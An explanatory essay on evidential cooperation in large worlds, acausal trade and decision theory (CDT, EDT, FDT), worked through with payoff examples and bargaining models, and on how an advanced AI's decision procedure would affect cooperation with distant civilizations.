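# Acausal cooperation between civilizations and the design of advanced AI

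## What is acausal cooperation between civilizations, and what does it have to do with AI?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot causally affect each other. They exchange no messages, goods or threats, and neither ever learns what the other did. But if they reason alike, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and this alone may give each a reason to help the other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose between actions.

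Oesterheld (2017) applied this idea to civilizations in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He argued that if the universe is large enough to hold many civilizations, people who take the values of distant ones into account gain evidence that some inhabitants of those civilizations do the same for them. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

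### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from a 1983 magazine column by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Twenty people get the same letter, and each has to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. The participants care only about their own bank balances, and the organiser tells them he picked them because they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

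| A player's payoff | All 19 others send C | All 19 others send D |
|---|---|---|
| She sends C | $38 | $0 |
| She sends D | $43 | $5 |

If *k* of the others send C, she gets 2*k* dollars for sending C and 2*k* + 5 for sending D. D therefore earns her $5 more whatever the others do, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. But if all twenty people follow this reasoning, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all sending C.

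Now let her own choice count as evidence. Let *p* be the probability that any particular other player sends C, given that she sends C, and let *q* be the same probability given that she sends D. Her expected payoff is 38*p* dollars from C and 38*q* + 5 from D, so C comes out ahead when

*p* − *q* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

For cooperation to be worthwhile, her cooperating has to raise the chance that each other player cooperates by a bit more than 13 percentage points, which amounts to two and a half extra cooperators on average. This is a much weaker correlation than she would have with copies of herself. If cooperating raises the chance from 40% to 55%, she expects $20.90 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting. If it raises the chance only to 50%, she expects $19.00 from cooperating and should defect.

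The threshold also falls as the number of players grows, because she gives up her $5 only once while more people might send her $2. It is a quarter of a percentage point with a thousand other players and a few ten-thousandths of a point with a million.

Hofstadter tried a version of this on real people. He wrote to twenty friends and offered each a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of the others, with money from *Scientific American*. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would take home $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15.

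His own argument for C was that if reason dictates an answer to the letter, everyone who reasons well will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Then either everyone chooses C and gets $57 each, or everyone chooses D and gets $19 each, so C is better. He used the word "superrational" for people who recognize this about themselves and one another.

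The result of the experiment gives some reason to doubt that argument. His friends were bright and had all read the same letter, but some cooperated and others defected. Even the cooperators he quotes had other reasons (one didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector). The most interesting reply came from a defector, Scott Buresh, who assumed that everyone else thought the way he did. He noticed that he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, took this as evidence about the others, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, without treating that choice as evidence about what the others would choose.

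Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on similar decision procedures, which he thinks is more rigorous than appealing to shared rationality. He also concedes that if he received such a letter, he would not think his choice came close to determining what the others do. The conditions for acausal cooperation usually fail between people on Earth, because they mostly have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

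### What different decision theories make of a twin

The standard test of whether *p* and *q* should matter to a rational player is the twin prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The payoffs here are the same as Hofstadter's for a single pair.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. A CDT agent can't causally affect her twin's choice, so she treats it as fixed. D earns her $2 more if he cooperates and $1 more if he defects, so she sends D. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1.

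Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would give her the best news about the world. If an EDT agent cooperates, she learns that her twin cooperates too and that she will get $3. If she defects, she learns that both will get only $1, so she cooperates.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, introduced a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Her twin runs the same procedure, so she should choose as if for both of them, and C is the better choice. An FDT agent therefore agrees with an EDT agent about the twin, but for a narrower reason, because she considers only correlations that come from shared reasoning. If a gene gave people both a taste for chewing gum and a throat disease, an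 FDT agent would not see that correlation as a reason to give up gum, while there is a long-standing dispute about whether an EDT agent should.

Cooperating can still be the better choice when the twin is imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) covers two players whose decisions are 80% correlated, so an FDT agent considering cooperation expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.8. With Hofstadter's dollar payoffs, and assuming that the players match equally often when the agent defects, cooperating is worth $2.40 on average and defecting $1.80. The two choices are worth the same when the players match five times in seven, or about 71% of the time. Against someone who does not share its decision procedure, such as a CDT agent, the FDT agent defects.

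Agents following any of these theories can also differ in whether they are updateless. Suppose, in Oesterheld's sequel to the donation game, that a postal worker with a near-perfect record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Choosing C now gives her almost no new evidence about the others, so an ordinary EDT agent switches to D. The postal worker has told everybody else something similar, so they switch too. Each would have been much richer if they had all committed to C beforehand, whatever they might hear. An updateless agent chooses C without such a commitment, because she follows the policy she would have chosen before learning her particular situation. In the twin's case, she would cooperate even after seeing the twin's answer.

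*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) raises the same issue with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind. In the variant, both boxes are transparent. An updateless agent who sees the $1 million still leaves the $1,000, even though she seems to have no reason left to do so, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the $1 million.

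None of this is settled, and professional opinion, if anything, leans toward CDT. Oesterheld reports a 2014 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% would take both boxes in the original problem, as a CDT agent does, and about 20% would take only the opaque one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further toward taking both. An experiment cannot decide the matter either. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and collects $3, a defender of CDT will reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway, so D would have paid $5. Oesterheld finds the arguments against CDT much stronger. His proposal does not depend on which rival theory replaces CDT, since most of them allow superrational cooperation.

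### A universe with many civilizations in it

The second premise is about physics. Light has had only a finite time to travel since the Big Bang, so there is a limit to how far anyone can see, and there is no reason to think that space ends at that limit. Oesterheld relies on physicists, chiefly the cosmologist Max Tegmark, and lists several theories, any one of which would be enough to support the premise. Space may simply be infinite, a model that Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular one available. The universe may go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse. Eternal inflation, a theory about the early expansion of the universe, implies many universes with different physical constants. Another candidate is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in a few informal polls. The literature on ECL usually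 calls all of these a "multiverse", including plain infinite space.

Nobody can observe the regions in question, and astronomers have found no other life even in the part of the universe they can observe, so nobody knows how common civilizations are. This could matter a lot if the universe is merely big, but it hardly matters if the universe is infinite with the same physics throughout, since any frequency above zero then yields plenty of civilizations. However, an agent who wants to add up value across an infinite universe may find that every option has the same infinite total.

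Oesterheld partly answers the empirical doubts. An agent who thinks the universe is only 50% likely to be large should still choose mostly as if it is, because her choice has the most influence in a large universe, where it is correlated with those of many others. He notes that this doesn't hold for someone who cares about the average welfare of all beings. That person has the most influence if the universe is small, so she should choose mostly as if it is small.

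### From the game to distant strangers

Together, the two premises lead again to something like the donation game, on a very large scale. In Oesterheld's example, a person cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others with her values. Or she can use the same resources to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. An agent somewhere out of reach has the opposite problem. She cares about art and about how interesting things are, and her world has about as much of both as it can hold, but it also contains a great deal of misery that she could relieve with few resources.

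Suppose two civilizations can't affect each other but face the same choice. Each can keep polishing its own nearly finished project or do something that strangers would value far more. If they reason about the choice alike, one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too, and if both help, each gets much more of what it wants than if both had kept to their own projects. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes this situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma. There are gains from trade, because any single goal tends to have diminishing returns within one universe and agents may care about other universes too, but nobody can communicate or enforce a deal.

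The money game carries over only in part. In the game, another player's D benefited only that player. In a large universe, some of the agents who reason like the suffering reducer also share her values, and she gains when they keep their resources for those values. Her decision to cooperate is therefore also evidence of a loss, since these agents will now be spending on strangers' goals. Treutlein's model includes both the gains and the losses. When the number of agents is large, what a single agent produces for herself becomes negligible, and the balance depends on how likely she thinks it is that the others have her values or different ones, and on what each side stands to gain or lose. The donation game's shrinking threshold is therefore too encouraging if applied directly to this case, because a large number of agents is not enough by itself to justify cooperating.

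Critics most dispute the claim that the decisions of agents who want different things are correlated. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If cooperation does make sense, the cooperators still need to know what to do. Oesterheld's answer is that each should pursue, in her own part of the universe, the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values (a compromise utility function).

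### Helping those who cannot help back

Ordinary cooperation between self-interested parties runs on reciprocity. ECL does not, and Oesterheld uses two more games to explain why.

In one thought experiment, six players sit in a circle. Each player can cooperate, which gives $5 to the next player, or defect, which gives $2 to herself. The player she can help can't help her directly; only the player before her can. Over many rounds, tit-for-tat might in principle carry her cooperation around the circle and back to her, but one player who failed to pass it on would break the chain. If the players' choices are correlated, cooperation can be worthwhile without such a chain. Even in a single round, she should cooperate if doing so raises the chance that the player before her cooperates by more than 40 percentage points (2 divided by 5), however many players there are.

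In the other game, the players form a long line instead of a circle. The first player has no one to receive money from, the last has no one to give it to, and no player knows her own position. A player's generosity can't cause anyone to give her money, however often they play. But because the line is long, she very probably has a predecessor, who faces the same choice with the same lack of information. If she cooperates, she can expect that her predecessor did too.

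The arrangement can break down if the players learn their positions. Number one sees that nobody can benefit her, so she defects. Number two works this out and defects, then number three, and so on. Updateless players avoid this because they stick to the policy they would have chosen before they learned their positions.

Civilizations may well stand in a line of this sort. Some will be vastly more powerful than others and able to help the weak easily, but can expect nothing from them in return. On this reasoning, a powerful civilization may still have grounds to help, because its choice is evidence about how other civilizations, which it will never meet, treat *its* values. But if it cooperates for superrational reasons, its choice is no evidence about agents who reject such reasons or have never considered them.

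### ECL and acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each predicts or simulates the other and acts on the prediction. For example, two programs might each have a copy of the other's source code and follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other one cooperates". This is much like tit for tat, but with each program responding to a prediction of the other's behavior instead of past experience of it. The difficulty is that the reasoning is circular, because the first program has to predict the second, whose choice depends on what the first will do. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that can sometimes avoid this circularity and cooperate.

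An agent who practises ECL does not need to model any particular partner, because her own deliberation is evidence of how similar agents deliberate. Oesterheld could therefore recommend ECL to humans, whereas writers on acausal trade mostly have superintelligent machines in mind. But ECL depends on there being agents elsewhere who think about the problem as she does, while an acausal trader could in principle deal with a thoroughly alien mind if it could predict that mind accurately. A trader also wants to know as much as possible about what its partner will do, but an ECL cooperator who learned what the others had chosen would be in the position of the player with the talkative postal worker, and would lose her reason to cooperate unless she was updateless.

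The distinction between superrationality and acausal trade is not sharp. Oesterheld suggests that superrationality may count as a special case of acausal trade, in which knowing that the other agent is similar takes the place of simulating it.

### Where AI comes in

Oesterheld wrote mainly for altruistic humans, but he thought that perhaps the most important practical step was to make sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. One reason is that if an advanced AI ends up deciding what a civilization does with most of its resources, whether that civilization cooperates with distant ones depends on how the AI makes decisions. Another is that people today can only roughly guess what other civilizations value and how anyone here could benefit them, while a much more capable system might do a great deal better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly suggested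 in 2014 that a civilization that builds its AI to be cooperative might thereby have more reason to hope that others do the same.

AI systems can also have exact twins, which humans have only in thought experiments, because anyone can copy software. Treutlein introduces evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) with a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents that have identical source code. He adds that if the potential gains are vast, it matters more that AI systems share humans' idealized views on decision theory.

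Interest in the subject has been uneven. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how the future might go well, tentatively suggests encouraging ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did some of the original research, but it is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to CLR's *Overview* of the literature.

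Whether a particular AI would take part depends on its decision procedure, its correlation with other agents, its values, and its beliefs. An AI that weighs only causal effects will generally find nothing to gain from helping civilizations it can never reach. Correlation here means how strongly the AI's choice is evidence about the choices of agents with different values. An AI that doesn't care what happens in distant places has nothing to gain from the agents who live there. The AI must also believe that such agents exist, and it needs some idea of what they want. Oesterheld guessed that developers would find the decision procedure easier to influence than the values or the beliefs.

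## What would a cooperating AI actually do?

An AI that takes part in ECL puts some of the resources within its own reach toward things that distant agents care about. To decide how much to give up, and for whom, it would work through something like this:

1. It estimates which agents exist elsewhere and how many of them reason about this choice as it does. Agents whose choices have nothing to do with its own give it no reason to cooperate, however many of them there are.
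2. It estimates what the similar agents want to happen in its part of the universe. Someone who cares only about her own galaxy drops out here, because the AI can do nothing for her.
3. It gives a weight to each set of values, including its own, and adds them up. The result is the compromise utility function.
4. It acts on that sum, which mostly means helping others where they gain a lot and it loses little.

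The arithmetic of helping is simple. Choosing the weights and finding out what distant agents want are much harder.

### Two civilizations with 100 units each

Suppose civilizations A and B cannot reach each other, and each is run by its own AI, which has 100 units of resources. A unit spent on the AI's own civilization's values yields 1, because the AI has already taken the best opportunities at home. A unit spent on the other civilization's values yields 3 by the other's standards. If both AIs spend everything on their own civilizations, each civilization gets 100. If both spend everything on the other, each gets 300. But if only A's AI helps, A gets nothing and B gets 400.

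Let *p* be the probability that B's AI helps, given that A's does, and let *q* be the same probability given that A's AI keeps its resources. A's AI expects 300*p* from helping and 100 + 300*q* from keeping, so helping is better only when

*p* − *q* > 1/3.

If helping raises the chance of help in return from 30% to 70%, A's AI expects 210 from helping and 190 from keeping its resources. If helping raises the chance only from 40% to 70%, the AI expects 210 from helping and 220 from keeping, so it should keep its resources. The rise needed to justify helping depends on how much more a unit is worth to the other civilization than to A. If a unit were worth 10 to the other civilization instead of 3, a rise of just over 10 percentage points would be enough.

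Doubt about whether B exists weakens the case for helping. If A's AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that B exists, helping has to raise the chance that an existing B would cooperate by more than about 67 percentage points. If the chance that B exists is one in three or lower, even perfect correlation is not enough to justify helping.

Oesterheld did a similar calculation for any number of agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each can either produce some amount of value for itself or produce some amount for each of *k* randomly chosen cooperators. Helping is better whenever *k* times the benefit to each recipient exceeds what the agent could have produced for itself. An agent in that position has no reason to favor its own values. He admits that the perfect symmetry is unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on it. In the example above, any advantage in serving the other side is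 enough if the correlation is perfect, but the advantage has to be more than fivefold if the correlation is 20 percentage points.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

A real AI would face many choices and many sets of values, so it needs a general rule. The compromise utility function gets its form from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that whenever everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high too. If everyone involved, and the compromise itself, maximizes expected utility, then the compromise has to be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions:

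*u*\* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ, with no *λ* below zero.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so an agent could even put all the weight on itself. It also doesn't imply that different cooperators must use the same weights. Treutlein proves this separately, assuming that each agent's utility is the sum of what every civilization contributes to it and that each civilization can smoothly trade one value off against another.

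AIs that use different weights miss gains from trade. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum of values keeps shifting resources until the rate at which it can turn one kind of value into another matches the ratio of its weights. Suppose A's AI stops where giving up 1 unit of A's value would produce 2 of B's, while B's AI stops where the exchange is one for one. A's AI could then give up 1 more unit of A's value, which brings B 2, and B's AI could give up 1.5 units of B's value, which brings A 1.5. A and B would each gain half a unit overall. The outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can get more without someone else getting less, only if both AIs stop at the same rate.

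Suppose that each AI in the invented example is biased toward home and gives its own civilization's values four times the weight of the other's. A unit spent at home then counts for 4 and a unit spent on the other civilization counts for 3, so both AIs spend everything at home and get 100 each, when they could have had 300 each.

If both AIs instead give A's values four times the weight of B's, A gets 400 and B gets nothing. This outcome is also Pareto optimal, but it shows that shared weights can be grossly unfair. In this example, any shared ratio between 1:3 and 3:1 leads both AIs to swap, because the set of possible outcomes has a corner at 300 each. With smooth trade-offs, every change in the weights changes what the AI should do.

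The assumption that utilities add up across civilizations also lets each AI act without knowing what the others are doing. It holds for total utilitarians, who add up welfare everywhere, but not for people who care about average welfare, or for someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and has no use for a second one. Cooperators would have to coordinate to serve such non-additive values, and they can't talk. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's games to show how much they lose as a result. Twenty people each decide whether to send a telegram, and if exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each. If the players can't tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which wins the money only about 20% of the time.

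### Whose weights?

Harsanyi, who was writing about social welfare, gave everyone's utility the same weight. But utility has no natural unit. If a function describes an agent's preferences, so does that function multiplied by 100. Adding up "unweighted" utilities therefore still involves choosing weights, because the scale chosen for each agent's utility determines how much it counts in the sum.

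One fix is to rescale every utility function so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Oesterheld rejects this because some agents would do better by staying out of the compromise. A millionaire who put half her resources into a beggar's wishes would get very little back. The problem remains even when agents are equally wealthy. One agent might care mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, while another only sorts outcomes into good and bad. Ordinary decisions barely change the first agent's utility but often move the second's from 0 to 1, so the compromise would nearly always favor the second.

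His criterion is that the weights should give every cooperator the same expected gain from the compromise. He concedes that this is underspecified. It isn't clear whether to measure the gain against a world where nobody cooperates or one where only the agent in question stays out, or whether agents with more resources should gain more. Suitable weights may not exist. In one of his examples, three players own six cakes in two flavors and can send each other pieces. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all the vanilla to whoever gets the most weighted value from it, and does the same with the strawberry. Barring ties, at least one player therefore ends up with no cake, although all three started with some.

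Another candidate is variance normalization, which rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld calls this a promising line of research, citing Owen Cotton-Barratt's result that, under certain assumptions, it is the only rule that gives everyone equal voting power. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 CLR post by Lukas Gloor, includes it in an ideal version of the compromise (MSR is the older name for ECL). It appeals to Gloor because it gives extra weight to values that are unusually hard to benefit, so that cooperators take the rare chances to help them.

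Treutlein uses a small game to argue against maximizing the sum of normalized utility functions. The first of two players can give up 1 unit of utility so that the second gains 3. The second has nothing to offer in return, because the action he would take anyway is already the best one for the first. The two utility functions vary equally over the four possible outcomes, so normalizing them changes nothing. Maximizing their sum therefore requires the first player to give up 1 unit and get nothing back, which a rational player would refuse to do.

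The example is a bit unfair, since the first player already has the best outcome available to him and no compromise could improve on it. But normalization tells him to pay all the same, because it never checks whether each party gains. Oesterheld turned down the 0-to-1 scale for the same fault, so the two authors agree that a compromise has to leave everyone better off. What Treutlein objects to is starting from a scale and accepting whatever outcome follows. He would choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. (Whether to choose as if one didn't yet know one's own position is a separate dispute, which depends on updatelessness.)

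### Bargaining with nobody

Treutlein uses bargaining theory to choose the outcome directly because, although nobody bargains in ECL, the cooperators still have to choose the same compromise out of very many. They might do so through a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate all pick because it stands out.

He thinks the best candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a compromise, and picks the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that point:

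(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

where *x* is what a party gets and *d* is its disagreement payoff. In the invented example, the disagreement point is 100 each and the solution is the full swap, with a gain of 200 on either side. Multiplying someone's utility by 100 multiplies every possible product by 100, so the winning outcome stays the same and the problem of units disappears.

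A less symmetrical case shows how the Nash solution divides the gains. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises in proportion to what either of them spends on her goals, while Bob's has diminishing returns. Without cooperation, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends about 1.85 on his own goals and the rest on hers. This raises Alice's utility to 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.8. Both spend the same amount on Bob's goals because, at that point, they can trade Alice's utility for Bob's at the same rate.

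The case for the Nash solution as a Schelling point is that a few plausible axioms single it out and that it is simple enough for others to find. Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers for it as for its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he acknowledges that this may be partly because John Nash is famous and his solution came first. Other civilizations won't have heard of Nash, so the argument has to rest mostly on the rule's simplicity.

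Would it be rational to stick to such a compromise? In a Nash equilibrium (a different idea of Nash's), each player does the best she can while taking the others' actions as fixed. If utilities add up across civilizations, the only such equilibrium is everyone pursuing their own values at home. Treutlein therefore uses the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. This is a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions go together, under which any action *a* that a player might take satisfies

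E[*u* | *a*] ≥ E[*u* | *a*′] for every alternative *a*′.

Each side of the inequality is the player's expected utility given that she takes a particular action, so it accounts for whatever that action reveals about the others. Twins who both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma are in a dependency equilibrium.

Whether cooperation works can depend on the number of players. In one of Treutlein's games, cooperating produces 2 for each of two value systems, while defecting produces 3 for a player's own and nothing for the other. With two players, each equally likely to hold either set of values, cooperation fails even if the two types' choices match perfectly. A player expects 4 from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting, because her own defection is certain to benefit her values and the other player's does so half the time. With ten players, cooperation can be an equilibrium.

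Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies, but so do many other outcomes. In the invented example, two others are both sides keeping everything, and A's AI giving everything while B's gives 40 units, which leaves A with 120 and B with 360. An AI could coherently believe that if it chooses the Nash bargaining solution, others will too, but it has no mathematical reason to believe this over the alternatives. How to justify that inference is one of the open problems Treutlein lists.

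It is also unclear which disagreement point to use, even with only two parties. The obvious choice is the outcome where everyone pursues their own values. But in ordinary bargaining, a party can improve its position by threatening something worse, and a compromise based on such threats can leave someone worse off than no cooperation. Treutlein expects threats to matter less in ECL because no one is present to make them.

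With three or more parties, a subgroup may do better on its own. In one game, each of three players gets 3 without cooperating, and the Nash solution gives them about 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7. The third player gets the most even though he can do little for the other two, who could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Oesterheld would warn the pair that excluding someone is evidence that others exclude them in turn. The strength of this evidence depends on how strongly the choices are correlated.

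Cooperation between two parties can also harm a third. In another of Treutlein's games, two players get 5 each if they pursue separate projects, and a third player, who benefits from both projects, gets 15. If the first two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No arrangement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. An AI could therefore know everyone's values exactly and still not know which group to cooperate with.

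### How fast the gains shrink

So far the players have mostly known who they are dealing with. In Treutlein's full model, bargaining takes place under incomplete information: each civilization has a type, which stands for its values and its options, and knows only its own. For a civilization of type *t* among *n* civilizations, expected utility is

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) *u*(*t*′, *t*),

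where *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what a civilization of type *t*′ produces for one of type *t*, *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that type *t* gives to any other civilization being of type *t*′, and the sum runs over all types. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters, so the gains depend on *p*.

Treutlein works through a case with two types, each of which thinks that other civilizations are more likely to share its own values than the other type's. How quickly the gains from cooperation fall depends on how quickly returns diminish. If utility grows with the square root of resources, the gains fall roughly with the square of the belief that the partner exists. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had called this a "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to exist and each side also gives less when it expects less. If utility grows with the logarithm of resources, as in Eric Drexler's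 optimistic "Paretotopia" scenario, the gains are larger and fall more slowly.

Putting numbers into Treutlein's formulas gives the following gains, as a percentage of what each type would get without cooperating:

| Probability that another civilization has the partner's values | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, 1 billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
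| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, lowering the belief from 50% to 25% removes nearly nine tenths of the gain. An AI with vast resources and logarithmic values would still gain something at 10%. But all these figures depend on the two types starting from the same prior beliefs, knowing the structure of the game and settling on the same solution. Treutlein thinks that dropping the shared prior could shrink the gains further or break the analysis.

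### What could an AI know about distant values?

Nobody can directly observe what other civilizations want, and Oesterheld claims only that people can get weak evidence about it. He considers evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution the most important approaches. If natural selection shapes most intelligent life, many civilizations may well share the concerns it tends to produce, such as concern for offspring, but they probably won't share tastes that arose from accidents of human history. Culture then changes the values that biology produced, since values also spread or die out with the societies that hold them.

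The AI would need to know the average values only of agents who reason about cooperation as it does and who care about what happens far away, not of everything that ever evolved. These agents may not be typical of their species.

More speculatively, a very capable AI might simulate other histories, running evolution or the growth of a society from many different starting points to see which values emerge. This might reveal which human values are flukes, but nobody could check the starting points against a real distant civilization, and any mistake in them would carry through to the results.

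Humans are the only sample for now. In the CLR post, Gloor suggests starting from the value systems on Earth and weighting them by how many proponents take ECL seriously and how much influence those people have. He would then make the weights more equal to correct for historical accident, perhaps using surveys of people's moral intuitions.

Oesterheld points out that a value system the AI knows little about won't affect its decisions much, even at a high weight, because the AI can't tell which actions would serve those values. It also matters whether distant values fall into a few clusters or whether there are nearly as many value systems as civilizations, which Treutlein leaves open. If there are nearly as many, the share of civilizations with any particular values shrinks as fast as the number of civilizations grows. What an agent does for itself may then no longer be negligible, and a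 huge universe could resemble a game with only a few players.

### Rules of thumb

In the CLR post, which he labels highly speculative, Gloor argues that consulting a detailed model of the compromise for every decision would be too laborious and error-prone. He recommends cooperation heuristics, simple rules that approximate the compromise. One is to help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains.

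Good heuristics are hard to find because the parties are in such different positions. Some values are more common than others, or easier to benefit. Some are so simple that every civilization has probably thought of them, while others are hardly known outside the place where they arose. Some civilizations may also have thought about ECL for far longer than others. These differences threaten the correlation that ECL depends on, because two agents in different positions may no longer face the same decision. Gloor answers that they can still face the same *general* decision about which method to use for picking heuristics. The same method can recommend quite different actions in different places.

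He thinks the main danger is superrationalizing, his term for when an agent thinks it is following one rule but is really following another. He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most cooperators share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few others share. A Straightforwardist is tempted to reason crudely and support whatever is popular, in the hope that everyone else will do the same. But crude reasoning attracts her only because it favors her values, so her choice is no evidence about what the Complicatedists do. They are tempted in the opposite direction, to be unusually careful about protecting minorities. Either way, the agent gives something up for a deal that the other side isn't keeping.

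Gloor thinks the AI should not simply include as many value systems as possible. Each additional one brings in more cooperators but also takes a share of everyone's attention, so the gains come from finding shared priorities and ways to help that take few resources, rather than from the number of participants. He would have people concentrate on values they know at first hand and set aside a little time, chosen at random, for unfamiliar ones. If civilizations elsewhere follow the same rule, they too will mostly help the values they know, which seems efficient.

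One of Oesterheld's own heuristics is that when cooperators are evenly split on an issue, neither side should spend anything on it. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on charities for and against gun control, which could agree to take offsetting amounts out of their budgets and give the money to a cause they both support.

This advice is for people, and some of it would apply less to an AI. Gloor grants that with unlimited computing power, the most inclusive compromise would bring the largest gains. An advanced AI could get much closer to that compromise than a person could, but more computation would not make up for missing evidence about who is out there. Superrationalizing could remain a problem if an AI's account of the rule it follows differs from what it actually does. Gloor tentatively thinks that working on priorities one's own values share with many others is safest, because an agent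 that misjudges the compromise has still done something it approves of. Helping values that have nothing in common with the agent's own can bring larger gains if they benefit a lot from the help, but the agent then has to be much more confident that ECL works.

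## Which decision procedures would lead an AI to cooperate?

In the example with 100 units on each side, helping was better for A's AI only if doing so raised the chance of help from B by more than a third. This test applies only to an AI that treats its own choice as evidence about B's, which some decision theories don't allow.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager* (2021), write the two main theories side by side. Both tell an agent to pick the act *a* with the highest expected value, but they use different probabilities:

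- EDT: the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*)
- CDT: the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*a* ⇒ *o*) × *V*(*o*)

*V*(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and *a* ⇒ *o* stands for "if I did *a*, *o* would happen".

A's AI can't affect B's AI, so B's AI would do the same thing whether A's AI helped or not. If *r* is the chance that B's AI helps, a CDT agent in A's position expects 300*r* from helping and 100 + 300*r* from keeping its resources. Keeping is better by 100 for every value of *r*, so the agent keeps everything, however much its help would be worth to B and even if it knows that B's AI is an exact copy of itself.

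An EDT agent applies the one-third test to the conditional probabilities *p* and *q*, wherever the correlation comes from. But both probabilities must account for everything the agent already knows, which is a serious restriction.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned "help" everywhere it runs. If B's AI runs the same procedure, A and B each end up with 300 units if it returns "help" and 100 if it doesn't. If B's AI runs a different procedure, it acts the same way whatever A's AI does, so A loses 100 units by helping, as in the CDT agent's calculation. Let *s* be the probability that the procedures are the same. Helping then changes A's expected total by 300*s* − 100 units, so the FDT agent helps when *s* is above one third. The EDT agent has the same threshold, but *s* may be much harder to establish than a correlation.

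The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant classifies decision theories by whether they use causes or evidence, whether the agent updates on what it learns, and whether they treat the agent as a physical object or an algorithm.

### When do two minds run the same procedure?

AIs built by different species will not share source code. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that two such AIs probably don't count as running the same procedure even if both follow FDT, and that they would therefore defect against each other.

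No real agent can carry out FDT exactly, because the calculations are too large. A's AI might estimate expected values by sampling random scenarios, while B's relies on rules of thumb. The two AIs then compute different mathematical functions, although both functions approximate the same ideal. If A's AI treats itself as setting only the output of its own function, it will treat B's output as unaffected by its choice, as a CDT agent would. The two AIs could happen to use the same approximation, but there are so many possible approximations that *s* would be tiny.

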